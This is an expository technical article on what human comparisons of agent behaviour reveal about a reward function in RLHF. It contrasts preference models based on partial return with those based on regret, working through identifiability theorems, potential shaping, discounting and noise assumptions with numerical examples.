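# What trajectory comparisons reveal about a reward function when people judge return and when they judge regret

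## Two models of how people compare behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to every step the agent takes. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function, but people can still judge the results. Someone who could not define a good backflip in numbers can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses choices like these to infer a reward function that would explain them. Developers of language models use RLHF to fine-tune their systems.

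Inferring a reward function from people's comparisons requires an assumption about what they judge when they choose. They may judge return, the total reward that each stretch of behaviour collected, or regret, how far each stretch fell short of the best the agent could have done. The assumption determines which features of the reward function the comparisons can reveal, and collecting more comparisons won't reveal the others.

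### The decision process

The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves it to a next state s' with probability T(s' | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives a reward r(s, a, s') for the transition. Many tasks have terminal states, such as a goal or a crash, after which all rewards are zero. The return is the sum of all rewards from some point onward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and the task is undiscounted when γ = 1.

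A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and V^π(s) is the return that an agent can expect from state s if it follows π. Three further quantities describe the best possible behaviour:

V*(s) = the largest value of V^π(s) over all policies

Q*(s, a) = the average, over next states s', of r(s, a, s') + γV*(s')

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

V* is the expected return from a state if the agent acts optimally from then on. Q* is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then acts optimally. The optimal advantage, A* = Q* − V*, is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so its size is the expected return lost by taking that action. An optimal policy takes only actions whose optimal advantage is zero. A task can have many optimal policies, because actions can tie, but it has only one V*, one Q* and one A*.

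### From choices to a reward function

A segment σ is a finite run of states and actions that a person sees and compares with another. A complete trajectory is a segment that runs from a start state to the end of the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought segment comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose a clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them.

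To get from answers to rewards, one supposes that the person gives each segment a score f(σ) and chooses between two segments with probability

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp f(σ₁) / [exp f(σ₁) + exp f(σ₂)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp f(σ₁) turns this into

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[f(σ₂) − f(σ₁)]) = logistic(f(σ₁) − f(σ₂))

so that only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 4 gives about 98%. Statisticians know the rule as the Bradley–Terry model and psychologists as a case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule; chess players will recognise the Elo system, in which a gap in rating points predicts the chance of winning. The rule builds in a particular kind of human error. People slip often when two segments are close and hardly ever when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues found this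 too optimistic about careless answers and added a 10% chance that the person responds at random.

The learner then searches for the reward function under which the recorded answers were most probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison adds

−[μ₁ log P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ preferred to σ₁)]

where (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose σ₁, (0, 1) if the person chose σ₂, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. A candidate reward function that gave the person's actual choice a 90% chance pays a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it a 10% chance pays about 2.3. If people really do follow the assumed rule, and the learner can consider every reward function, then with unlimited data the loss reaches its minimum at exactly those reward functions that reproduce the true choice probabilities. There may be a great many of them.

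### One rule, two scores

Nothing so far fixes the score f. In the return model, which Christiano and colleagues used and most later work has kept, the score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards along the segment:

f(σ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

(Christiano and colleagues left out the discount, which amounts to supposing that people do not care when in a clip something good happens.) Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a different score, the sum of optimal advantages:

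f(σ) = A*(s₀, a₀) + γA*(s₁, a₁) + γ²A*(s₂, a₂) + …

Every term in the sum is zero or negative. Flipping the sum's sign gives the segment's regret, which is zero if every action in the segment was optimal and positive otherwise. The regret model puts regret into the logistic rule with the sign reversed, so that people tend to choose the segment with less regret. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), writes both models as a single formula, a logistic function of summed values g(s, a, s'), where g is the reward in the return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. The same program can fit g in either case, but the meaning of the fitted values depends on the model.

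A figure in the 2022 paper illustrates how much the two models can differ. An agent on a grid receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps away from the goal, and in the other it takes two steps towards it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so under the return model a person is equally likely to choose either. Their regrets are 4 and 0, so under the regret model a person chooses the segment that moves towards the goal about 98% of the time. Partial return leaves out where a segment starts and ends, which is all that distinguishes the two segments in this task.

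The two scores can also rank a pair of segments in opposite orders. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before impact, with a total reward of zero. In the other, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape and receives a small negative reward. The first segment has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret if the escape was the best driving available. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the second segment, though experiments are needed to show how people judge segments in general.

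### Regret when outcomes are certain

The 4 and the 0 are easiest to obtain from another expression for regret, valid when each action leads to one certain next state. Take an undiscounted task. Since the next state is certain, Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is simply rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁), and the regret of one transition is

V*(sₜ) − [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)]

This is the value the agent had in hand before the step, less the reward it picked up and the value it has left. Over a segment of two steps the total is

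V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁) + V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)

The value of the middle state appears once with each sign and drops out. The same happens to every intermediate state in a longer segment, which leaves

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

With discounting, the value of the end state is multiplied by γⁿ for a segment of n steps, and the cancellation works as before. Suppose both grid segments start five steps from the goal, so V*(start) = −5. The segment that moves two steps away from the goal ends seven steps from it, so V*(end) = −7 and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Each wrong step earns a reward of −1 and requires another step to undo it. The segment that moves two steps towards the goal ends three steps from it, so V*(end) = −3 and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0.

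The formula also shows when the two models agree. If two segments share a start state, V*(start) cancels in the comparison, leaving partial return plus the value of the end state. If both segments also finish in terminal states, the end values are zero and only the partial returns remain. A person who judges regret and a person who judges return therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities when they compare complete trajectories from the same start in a task without randomness. The models differ on segments that stop in the middle of a task or begin in different places, and on tasks with randomness.

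### Regret when chance intervenes

Knox and colleagues use a small gamble in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0 and a risky action gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The task ends after either action. The risky action has an expected reward of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so it is optimal and V*(start) = 0.5. The start-and-end formula assigns a regret of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 to the safe action, 0.5 − 11 = −10.5 to a winning gamble, and 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5 to a losing one. Regret is supposed to measure mistakes, so it should not be negative when the gamble wins, and the optimal action should not have a much higher regret than the suboptimal one when the gamble loses.

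The cure is to take the luck out. For any transition, luck is the gap between what the agent got and what it could expect:

[rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)] − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)

Adding this luck term to the one-step regret cancels the bracket and leaves V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ), which is −A*(sₜ, aₜ). This advantage form gives the gamble a regret of 0, whether the agent wins or loses, and the safe action a regret of 0.5. When nothing is random, the luck term is zero and the two forms agree, so the advantage form can define regret in every case.

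The start-and-end formula still describes a possible way of judging, in which people weigh how things turned out and what prospects remain. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a third model, called change in expected return, and keeps the word regret for the advantage form. Its example is a vehicle that enters a tunnel and comes out of another at random, where one exit deducts 50 points and ends the task. Someone who judges by change in expected return favours the vehicle that ended up better off, while someone who judges by regret favours the one whose driver chose better. The paper also gives the example of a lottery, where comparisons of return can establish that winning is better than losing, and comparisons of regret can establish the independent fact that buying the ticket was a mistake.

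The regret model requires more of both the judge and the learner than the return model does. The judge has to recognise good play, which means knowing roughly what each position is worth. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a score in between the two, describes this as the regret model's main assumption. The learner has to recompute or approximate V* and Q* each time it revises its guess of the reward function, because both depend on that function, whereas under the return model it only has to add up rewards.

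### What unlimited data can settle

Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they give the same answer probabilities for every comparison, so collecting more answers cannot separate them. The ambiguity of a kind of data is the set of changes to the reward function that leave these probabilities unchanged. Under the logistic rule, two reward functions are indistinguishable exactly when they give the same score difference for every pair of segments that people compare, because the logistic function is strictly increasing.

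The last condition matters because "unlimited data" means unlimited answers to a particular set of questions. The theorems of Knox and colleagues allow all pairs of segments of some fixed length. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) allows segments of any length, so a person might compare a single transition with no behaviour. Fewer reward functions can produce the same answers when the set of questions is wider.

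How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on what the reward function is for, and the literature uses "identifiable" in two senses. In the strong sense, a reward function is identifiable if the data single it out, or at least narrow it down to a precisely described family. Skalse and colleagues work with such families and check, for each application, whether every member would give the same result. Knox and colleagues use a weaker standard, calling a preference model identifiable if every reward function that fits unlimited data perfectly has the same set of optimal policies as the true one. This must hold in every task and for every segment length, so a single counterexample shows that a model is not identifiable. The standard also covers the discount factor, which Knox and colleagues treat as unknown and Skalse and colleagues take as given.

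In the grid task, rewards of −1 per step and −2 per step have the same optimal policies. Data that could not distinguish them would fail to recover the reward but would still recover everything an agent needs to act well in that grid. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) says the regret model has more desirable identifiability properties than the return model. The theorem behind that remark is about optimal policies, so it does not imply that comparisons of regret determine the reward function itself more closely.

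### Four changes to a reward function

Four kinds of change do most of the work in describing what comparisons can and cannot reveal.

Potential shaping picks any function Φ of the state that is zero at terminal states and replaces the reward with

r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Shaping adds reward when the agent enters a state with high Φ and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Along a segment of n steps, the intermediate terms cancel, as the state values did in the derivation of regret, and the partial return changes by γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start). For a complete trajectory the end term is zero, so the return changes only by −Φ(start), which the agent cannot affect, and the optimal policies stay the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this. It also proved that, apart from positive linear transformations, no other change is guaranteed to preserve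 the optimal policies without further knowledge of the task. If Φ = V*, the shaped reward is r + γV*(s') − V*(s), which is the optimal advantage in a task without randomness. In such a task, a person who judges regret under r therefore answers exactly like a person who judges return under this shaped reward.

Successor redistribution changes the rewards for the different states that an action might lead to but keeps their average the same. In the gamble, payoffs of 1 and 0 average 0.5, and so do payoffs of 11 and −10. Q* depends on the rewards only through these averages, so Q* and the optimal policies stay the same. The equivalence holds only at those odds. If the chance of winning fell to 30%, the first gamble would still be worth taking, but the second would lose 3.7 on average. Where nothing is random, redistribution can change only the rewards of transitions that never happen. If the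 reward does not depend on the next state, redistribution cannot change it at all.

A constant shift adds the same number c to the reward of every non-terminal transition. If every trajectory from a given state has the same number of steps, all of them gain the same amount and their ranking does not change. In a variable-horizon task, trajectories from the same state can end after different numbers of steps. A positive shift then adds more to the longer ones, which can change the ranking. In the grid task, adding 2 to every step turns the reward of −1 into +1, so the best policy is no longer to reach the goal quickly but to never reach it. Researchers pad segments that end early with absorbing transitions, which are zero-reward steps from a terminal state to itself. These steps keep their zero reward under the shift, which matters when the data include them. In a discounted task that never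 ends, a constant shift is equivalent to potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This equivalence fails when there is a terminal state, because Φ has to be zero there.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. V*, Q*, A*, partial return and regret all grow by that factor, and the optimal policies do not change. Whether comparisons can detect it depends on something outside the reward function. Written in full, the choice rule contains a parameter β for how consistently people choose:

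P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(β[f(σ₁) − f(σ₂)])

A larger β means fewer errors. Only the product of β and the score difference enters the formula, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. If a judge picks the better of two segments 90% of the time, halving either β or every reward lowers that to 75%. Comparisons therefore determine the scale of the reward only if the noise level is known independently. Skalse and colleagues take β as given, so scaling is not among the ambiguities in their results for noisy comparisons. Knox and colleagues set β to 1 in most of their paper because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing β. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead fixes the scale by convention. It considers a reward that is a weighted sum of features and requires the weights to add up to one, which allows the noise level to be estimated from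 the data.

In a noiseless comparison, people make no errors and always choose the segment with the higher score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) assumes this for judgements of regret over complete trajectories. The answers then contain only an ordering, so a narrow win looks the same as a wide one. With logistic noise, people make more errors when the scores are closer, so the frequency of errors reveals the size of the gap.

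## What comparisons of return determine

If people judge return, their comparisons can determine the reward of every step an agent could take, or they can fail to determine even which action is best. The outcome depends on which segments people compare and on the errors they make.

Skalse and colleagues assume favourable conditions, in which tasks have finitely many states and actions and a known discount factor below 1, and people err according to the logistic rule with a known β. A task that ends counts as staying in its terminal state forever with zero reward, so every complete trajectory is infinitely long.

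### Segments of any length

Suppose people compare every pair of segments that could occur, whatever their lengths. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues shows that unlimited answers then determine the reward of every transition that has a probability above zero in the environment. Only the rewards of impossible transitions stay unknown, and no agent will collect those.

The proof needs one comparison per transition. One segment consists of that transition alone. The other is the empty segment, in which the agent is in some state and does nothing, so its return is zero. Under the return model

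P(transition preferred to nothing) = logistic(β r(s, a, s'))

and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a, s') = (1/β) log[P / (1 − P)]

If β = 1, a step has a reward of 1 if people prefer it to nothing 73% of the time, 0 if they prefer it 50% of the time, and −1 if they prefer it 27% of the time. Because the calculation can be done separately for each state that an action might lead to, it reveals successor redistribution, which changes the rewards of individual outcomes but keeps their average the same.

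Asking a person to compare a single step with an empty clip is odd, since nobody can watch an empty clip. In effect, the question is whether the step is better or worse than nothing, which is an absolute judgement in the form of a comparison. Other pairs of unequal length would also give information about the constant c that comparisons between single steps leave undetermined in the rewards. When one step is compared with two, the constant adds c to the first return and c + γc to the second, so the gap between them changes by γc and the answers depend on c.

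### Complete trajectories

Comparisons reveal less about the reward function when people see only complete trajectories from start states, because the return does not show when the reward arrived. Suppose an agent in a corridor moves from the start to a middle state and then to the end, with γ = 0.9. Rewards of 0 and then 1 give a return of 0.9, as do rewards of 0.9 and then 0. No comparison of complete trajectories can distinguish these two reward functions, although one that involved the first step alone would.

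The second reward function is the first one after potential shaping with Φ = 1 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere. Over the first n steps of any trajectory, the shaping terms add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate potentials cancel. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ takes only finitely many values. Shaping therefore lowers the return of a complete trajectory by Φ(s₀). The gap between the returns of two trajectories changes by the difference between their starting potentials, so all the gaps stay the same only if Φ has the same value k at every start state.

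This gives half of Theorem 3.9, by which logistic comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to shaping with the same potential k at all start states and any change to unreachable transitions, which lie on no possible path from a start state. If people reported each trajectory's exact return instead of comparing pairs, k would also have to be zero (Theorem 3.7). Comparisons can't determine k because they depend only on differences in return.

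The other half of the theorem is that nothing else can hide. The choice probabilities give the return of every complete trajectory relative to some reference trajectory, so two indistinguishable reward functions, r and r', must have returns G and G' that differ by a constant: G' = G − k. Now pick a reachable state s, a path ζ of n steps that leads to it from a start state, and any continuation ξ from s onward. The return of the whole trajectory is G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ), and likewise for G'. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

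G(ξ) − G'(ξ) = [k − G(ζ) + G'(ζ)] / γⁿ

The right-hand side does not mention the continuation, so every continuation from s has the same gap. Call this gap Φ(s). It is k at a start state, where ζ can be empty, and zero at a terminal state, where both returns are zero. A trajectory's return is its first reward plus γ times the return of the rest, so the difference between the two reward functions on any reachable transition works out as

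r'(s, a, s') − r(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

which is potential shaping.

Neither shaping nor changing the rewards of unreachable transitions affects what an agent should do from the start states. Shaping preserves the optimal policies, and the agent never encounters unreachable transitions unless someone moves it to an environment with different dynamics. Logistic comparisons of complete trajectories therefore determine how the agent should act, even though they leave the reward partly unknown.

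The designer can reduce the remaining ambiguity by knowing something about the form of the reward. For instance, if the reward may depend only on the state and action, shaping in a random environment often breaks this rule, because γΦ(s') varies with the next state. Skalse and colleagues note that some shaping is usually still possible under this restriction. In a deterministic task, all shaping is still possible, because the state and action determine the next state.

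### Equal lengths and the constant shift

Knox and colleagues proved that the return model is not identifiable, and one of their arguments applies even when people make logistic errors. This looks like a contradiction of Theorem 3.8, but Knox and colleagues consider only comparisons between segments of one fixed length n. A constant shift of c then adds

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

to both partial returns and cancels. There is no empty segment in the data, or any other pair of unequal length, to show where zero lies.

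In a discounted task without terminal states, the shift does no harm because it equals potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, which adds γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c to each transition's reward. If γ = 0.9 and c = 2, then Φ = −20, each step gains 2, and every infinite trajectory gains 20. Because Φ is the same at all start states, Theorem 3.9 implies that comparisons of complete trajectories cannot detect the shift here either.

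In variable-horizon tasks, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which behavior is best. Suppose an agent can take a three-step route with a total reward of 5 or a six-step route with a total reward of 4, with no discounting. Adding c to the reward at each step makes the totals 5 + 3c and 4 + 6c, so the longer route becomes better once c exceeds one third. Comparisons of equal-length segments, taken while both routes are still under way, would be the same before and after the shift. A comparison of the two complete routes would reveal the shift, because the shift adds 3c to one total and 6c to the other.

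When people compare only single transitions, every value of the constant in a learned reward function fits the data equally well, so their answers do not determine which value the program learns. Including absorbing transitions in the data can help, because their reward stays at zero. Knox and colleagues suggest that this weakness may partly explain why researchers often make every task last a fixed number of steps.

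Comparing only segments of a fixed length can also leave more than a constant undetermined. In a task with two states and a single action that moves the agent from either state to the other, every two-step segment contains one trip in each direction. Without discounting, all such segments have the same return, so people's answers are evenly split whatever the rewards are. Comparing one-step segments would show which direction has the higher reward. Skalse and colleagues list the effect of minimum and maximum lengths as an open problem, so the exact ambiguity of equal-length comparisons in an arbitrary task is still unknown.

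### What people's errors reveal

Theorems 3.8 and 3.9 both use how often people err to measure the gap between two returns. With β = 1, people who choose the better trajectory 60%, 90% or 99% of the time reveal a gap of about 0.4, 2.2 or 4.6. If people never erred, all three rates would be 100%, and the learner could infer only the order of the returns. Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones, at least when the learner has unlimited answers and knows how the noise works.

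Rewards are harder to measure with a limited number of answers. A transition with a reward of 10 loses to the empty segment about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a data set of ordinary size would contain no errors from which to estimate the reward. For small gaps, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that telling a gap of δ from a gap of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

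How much the order of returns alone can determine about the reward function depends on the task. For noiseless comparisons of segments of any length, Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds on which changes to the reward function are undetectable (Theorem 3.10). Positive scaling is always undetectable because it multiplies every return by the same positive number. A change to the rewards of possible transitions can go undetected only if it preserves the order of those rewards and keeps zero at zero. Any other change would alter the ranking of two single steps, or of a single step and the empty segment.

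Ranking segments by return can give information about the sizes of rewards, but only where the task offers sums that determine them. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once gives the same return as taking the first action twice, so people who never err will call the two segments equal. Any other reward function that fits the data must preserve this tie and therefore the ratio between the two rewards, so only the scale is free. Now suppose the agent collects one positive reward and then nothing forever. Every segment that contains the rewarding step has a higher return than every segment that doesn't, whether the reward is 1 or 1,000, so the comparisons don't reveal its size.

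For noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the ambiguity (Theorem 3.11). These comparisons leave the reward function undetermined at least up to potential shaping with equal potential at the start states, positive scaling, and changes to the reward on unreachable transitions. In some tasks the ambiguity is larger, and nobody has described the full set of transformations.

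If nothing in the task is random, the order of complete trajectories is still enough to choose the best actions, because the best trajectory is the one ranked highest. The order is not enough when outcomes depend on chance, as in the gamble of the previous section, or when people see only short segments.

### Two best actions behind one ranking

Knox and colleagues built a task without randomness to show how short segments fail. In the first state, the agent can stop at once for a reward of −10 or move to a second state, where it can move back or leave the task. Every move other than stopping at once earns −4 under the true reward function and −6 under an alternative. Leaving through the second state takes two moves, for a total of −8 under the true reward function and −12 under the alternative. The agent should therefore leave through the second state under the true reward function but stop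 at once under the alternative.

If people compare single transitions without error, they judge the three ordinary moves equal and prefer each of them to stopping. They give these answers whether an ordinary move has a reward of −4 or −6, because both are higher than the −10 for stopping. But the best action depends on whether the rewards of two ordinary moves add up to less than −10, and no segment in the data contains two moves.

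Longer segments do not solve the problem, because the task can be made longer too. Knox and colleagues describe how to make the detour one step longer than the segments. For segments of two steps, the detour takes three moves, and each ordinary move might have a reward of −3 or −4. Two such moves total −6 or −8, both above −10, but three total −9 or −12, which fall on opposite sides of it. The same problem arises for any fixed length n if the true reward per move is slightly above −10/(n + 1) and the alternative is slightly below it.

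Logistic errors would help to a degree. In the version with single transitions, the gap between stopping and an ordinary move is 6 if the move's reward is −4, and 4 if it is −6. People would mistakenly choose stopping about once in 400 comparisons with the larger gap and once in 56 with the smaller, so enough data would tell these two reward functions apart. It would not distinguish the true reward function from one that subtracts 3 from the reward of every move, including stopping. Stopping then has a reward of −13 and an ordinary move −7, so the gap is still 6 and the error rate is unchanged. But the detour now has a return of −14, which makes stopping the best action again. Only a comparison of trajectories of unequal length, such as the whole detour against stopping at once, can rule this out. That comparison works even if people make no errors, because the detour has the higher return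 under the true reward and the lower return under the shifted one.

### Preferences over lotteries

People who never make mistakes can still reveal the relative sizes of differences in return if they compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over complete trajectories. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 10, 6 and 0. Someone who judges by expected return will be indifferent between the middle trajectory for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. If the middle return were 3, the order would be the same, but the person would be indifferent when the chance of the best was 30%. These probabilities provide the information that error rates provide in ordinary comparisons.

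John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices of this kind determine a utility function up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Skalse and colleagues translate this result from returns to rewards. Multiplying all returns by a positive number corresponds to scaling the reward, and adding a constant to all returns corresponds to shaping with the same potential at every start state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of learning rewards from demonstrations, proves a matching equivalence for trajectories that begin in a given state.

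Preferences over lotteries determine the reward up to positive scaling, shaping with equal potential at the start states, and changes to unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.12). Logistic comparisons of complete trajectories determine it up to the same changes if β is unknown. All the rewards that remain possible have the same best behaviour from the start states. The usual question shows a person video clips of single outcomes, but to choose between lotteries, the person would have to see what else could have happened and how likely it was. They would also have to weigh risks by expected return, without any extra dislike of bad outcomes.

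### The discount factor

A learner cannot infer the discount factor γ from comparisons of single transitions. The partial return of one transition is its undiscounted reward, so every value of γ predicts the same answers.

The choice of γ can change which policy is optimal. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 and finish, or take a step with no reward followed by one with a reward of 6. The second option is worth 6γ. With γ = 0.9 this is 5.4, so the agent should wait, and with γ = 0.8 it is 4.8, so the agent should take the 5. Comparisons of single transitions don't distinguish these cases, because the rewards are 5, 0 and 6 in both. If people compared the two whole options with β = 1, they would choose to wait about 60% of the time if γ is 0.9 and 45% if it is 0.8, so their choices would reveal which value is correct.

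Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of preference learning, which fine-tune language models, treat each comparison as between segments of length 1. A missing discount factor γ does no harm if the task ends after that step, because there is no later reward to discount. In a longer task, the designer has to get γ from a source other than the comparisons.

### When the noise is not logistic

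Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the precise structure of the noise, which people are unlikely to match exactly. This puts at risk the claims about what people's answers determine, but not the ambiguities due to shaping and the constant shift. If choice probabilities depend only on the difference between two returns, a change to the reward function that preserves all the differences cannot show up in the data, whatever the shape of the curve relating difference to probability.

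A small departure from the assumed noise can change which action looks best. In the earlier task, where stopping has a reward of −10 and each ordinary move has a reward of −4, suppose people answer at random 10% of the time, the rate that Christiano and colleagues built into their model. They will then choose even the worst transition over nothing in at least 5% of comparisons. If the learner ignores the random answers and applies the logistic formula to each transition, it infers a reward of about −2.6 for an ordinary move and −2.9 for stopping. Two ordinary moves then appear to total −5.3, so stopping at once looks best, although the detour actually has the higher return. More data would only make the learner more confident in the wrong values. A learner whose model included the 10% rate could correct for it.

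But the learner may not need to know the curve in advance. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies language models that learn from comparisons when the curve linking reward gaps to choice probabilities is completely unknown. Reward gaps must add up, so the gap between responses A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. On the logistic curve each gap is 2.2, so the gap between A and C is 4.4 and people should prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. If the noise is Gaussian instead, the same reasoning gives 99.5%. How often people actually prefer A to C is therefore evidence about the curve.

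Enough triples of this kind nearly determine the curve. Suppose a second reward function, paired with a different curve, predicts all the same choice rates. Its gaps must then be an increasing function m of the true gaps, and because gaps add up in both, m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). The only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant. Kallus concludes that rich enough comparisons determine the reward up to one positive scale and a separate shift for each prompt. The shifts don't affect which response to a prompt is best, and they remain undetermined because people only compare responses to the same prompt. Similarly, comparing only trajectories with a common start would leave the potentials of the start states undetermined.

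This is the best available answer to the objection, but it requires the same curve to govern every comparison and the comparisons to include triples with gaps of practically every size. A finite list of segments cannot provide all those gaps, so in a small task the data would narrow the curve down without determining it. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), by contrast, calls it "difficult, if not impossible" to recover the true reward when the curve is unknown, and offers a training method that uses only the direction of people's preferences.

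The condition that everything share one curve is probably the harder one to meet. Xing considers people with limited attention, for whom the log-odds of a choice are

default + attention × gap

where the default covers habits such as favouring the first option. If attention is the same in every comparison and there is no default, it merely rescales the reward. If it varies, a choice rate of 60% might mean a gap of 0.4 that people examined closely or a gap of 4 that they mostly missed. Xing proves that choice rates alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults, whichever method the learner uses.

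Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right in every comparison. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C, and most people choose correctly in each of the three comparisons. But they attend ten times as closely when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C. B therefore beats C by a much larger margin than A does, and a standard logistic fit ranks B first.

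Some evidence suggests that real answers depart from a single logistic curve. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models, Xing found that the log-odds around cycles of models differ from a sum of zero by more than chance would explain. No set of scores can reproduce such data under the logistic rule. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but so would a shared curve of another shape, as the example with A, B and C shows, so the votes do not establish which is at work. A second data set, of perceptual judgements, bears more directly on the assumption of a shared curve. In it, the rate at which choices became more consistent as the gap grew varied sixfold between people.

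A further risk is that some people may answer backwards. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each labeller an unknown reliability, which is negative for someone who systematically prefers the worse option. Comparisons then determine rewards and reliabilities only up to a joint rescaling and shift, and the rescaling can be negative. Reversing the sign of every reward and reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data alone cannot determine whether most labellers are reliable or most answer backwards. The paper's method starts with equal trust in all labellers and all rewards at zero, so the majority determines the direction, which is correct only if that majority is reliable.

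Additional questions can recover some of the information that varying noise hides. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume Gaussian noise with a separate unknown spread for each response. Under this assumption, adding a constant to all rewards does not change the comparison probabilities, nor does multiplying all rewards and spreads by the same positive number. They therefore also ask whether each response's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, its average reward must be 1 and its spread about 1. Two such rates determine both unknowns. The thresholds supply a fixed zero, as the empty segment did in Theorem 3.8, and a fixed unit. In their experiments, however, they derived the threshold labels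 from the scores of other reward models or of judges, including language models, so the zero and the unit were only as reliable as those scores.

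## What comparisons of regret determine

Regret has a fixed zero, because the best action in any state has no regret. People's comparisons of regret therefore determine how the agent should act, even if they give only an ordering. Comparisons of return over segments of equal length lack a fixed zero, so they can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward. If people also err according to the logistic rule, their comparisons of regret determine the regret of every action. These comparisons don't determine the value of any state, and they lead to good behaviour only if the people answering know what good behaviour is.

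### From zero regret to the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues proved (Theorem 3.1) that the regret model is identifiable in their sense, so unlimited comparisons of segments of any fixed length n determine the optimal policies. The theorem requires the people who answer only to choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and to choose each equally often when the regrets are equal. People who follow the logistic rule meet this requirement, as do people who never err.

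The proof starts from the fact that a segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. (This needs a γ above zero, since otherwise mistakes after the first step would count for nothing.)

Every state is also the start of at least one zero-regret segment. Each state has at least one optimal action, and an agent can take any optimal action there and then keep choosing optimal actions for the remaining n − 1 steps, whichever states it reaches. So together, the zero-regret segments contain every optimal action in the task and no suboptimal ones.

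People's choices rank all the segments by regret, and the zero-regret segments tie for first because regret cannot be negative. A learner can identify the optimal actions in each state from the actions in these top-ranked segments. A policy is optimal exactly when it takes only these actions. Any other reward function that fits the data perfectly produces the same choice probabilities, so it has the same ranking and the same optimal policies.

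This argument depends only on which segments rank highest, so the size of the gap between two segments is irrelevant. The segment ranked highest by return collects the most reward in n steps, but it may leave the agent in a bad state afterwards.

In the two tasks where perfect rankings by return failed, rankings by regret change when the best action changes. Suppose a win in the gamble gives a reward of either 11 or 9, a loss gives −10, and the safe action gives 0. People who judge return rank the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss in both cases. People who judge regret rank both outcomes of the gamble above the safe action if a win gives 11, and below it if a win gives 9. In the detour task, stopping at once has a regret of 2 if each ordinary move gives −4, and setting out on the detour has a regret of 2 if each gives −6, so the preferred first action switches.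 Knox and colleagues note that the start-and-end form of regret fails on the gamble just as return does.

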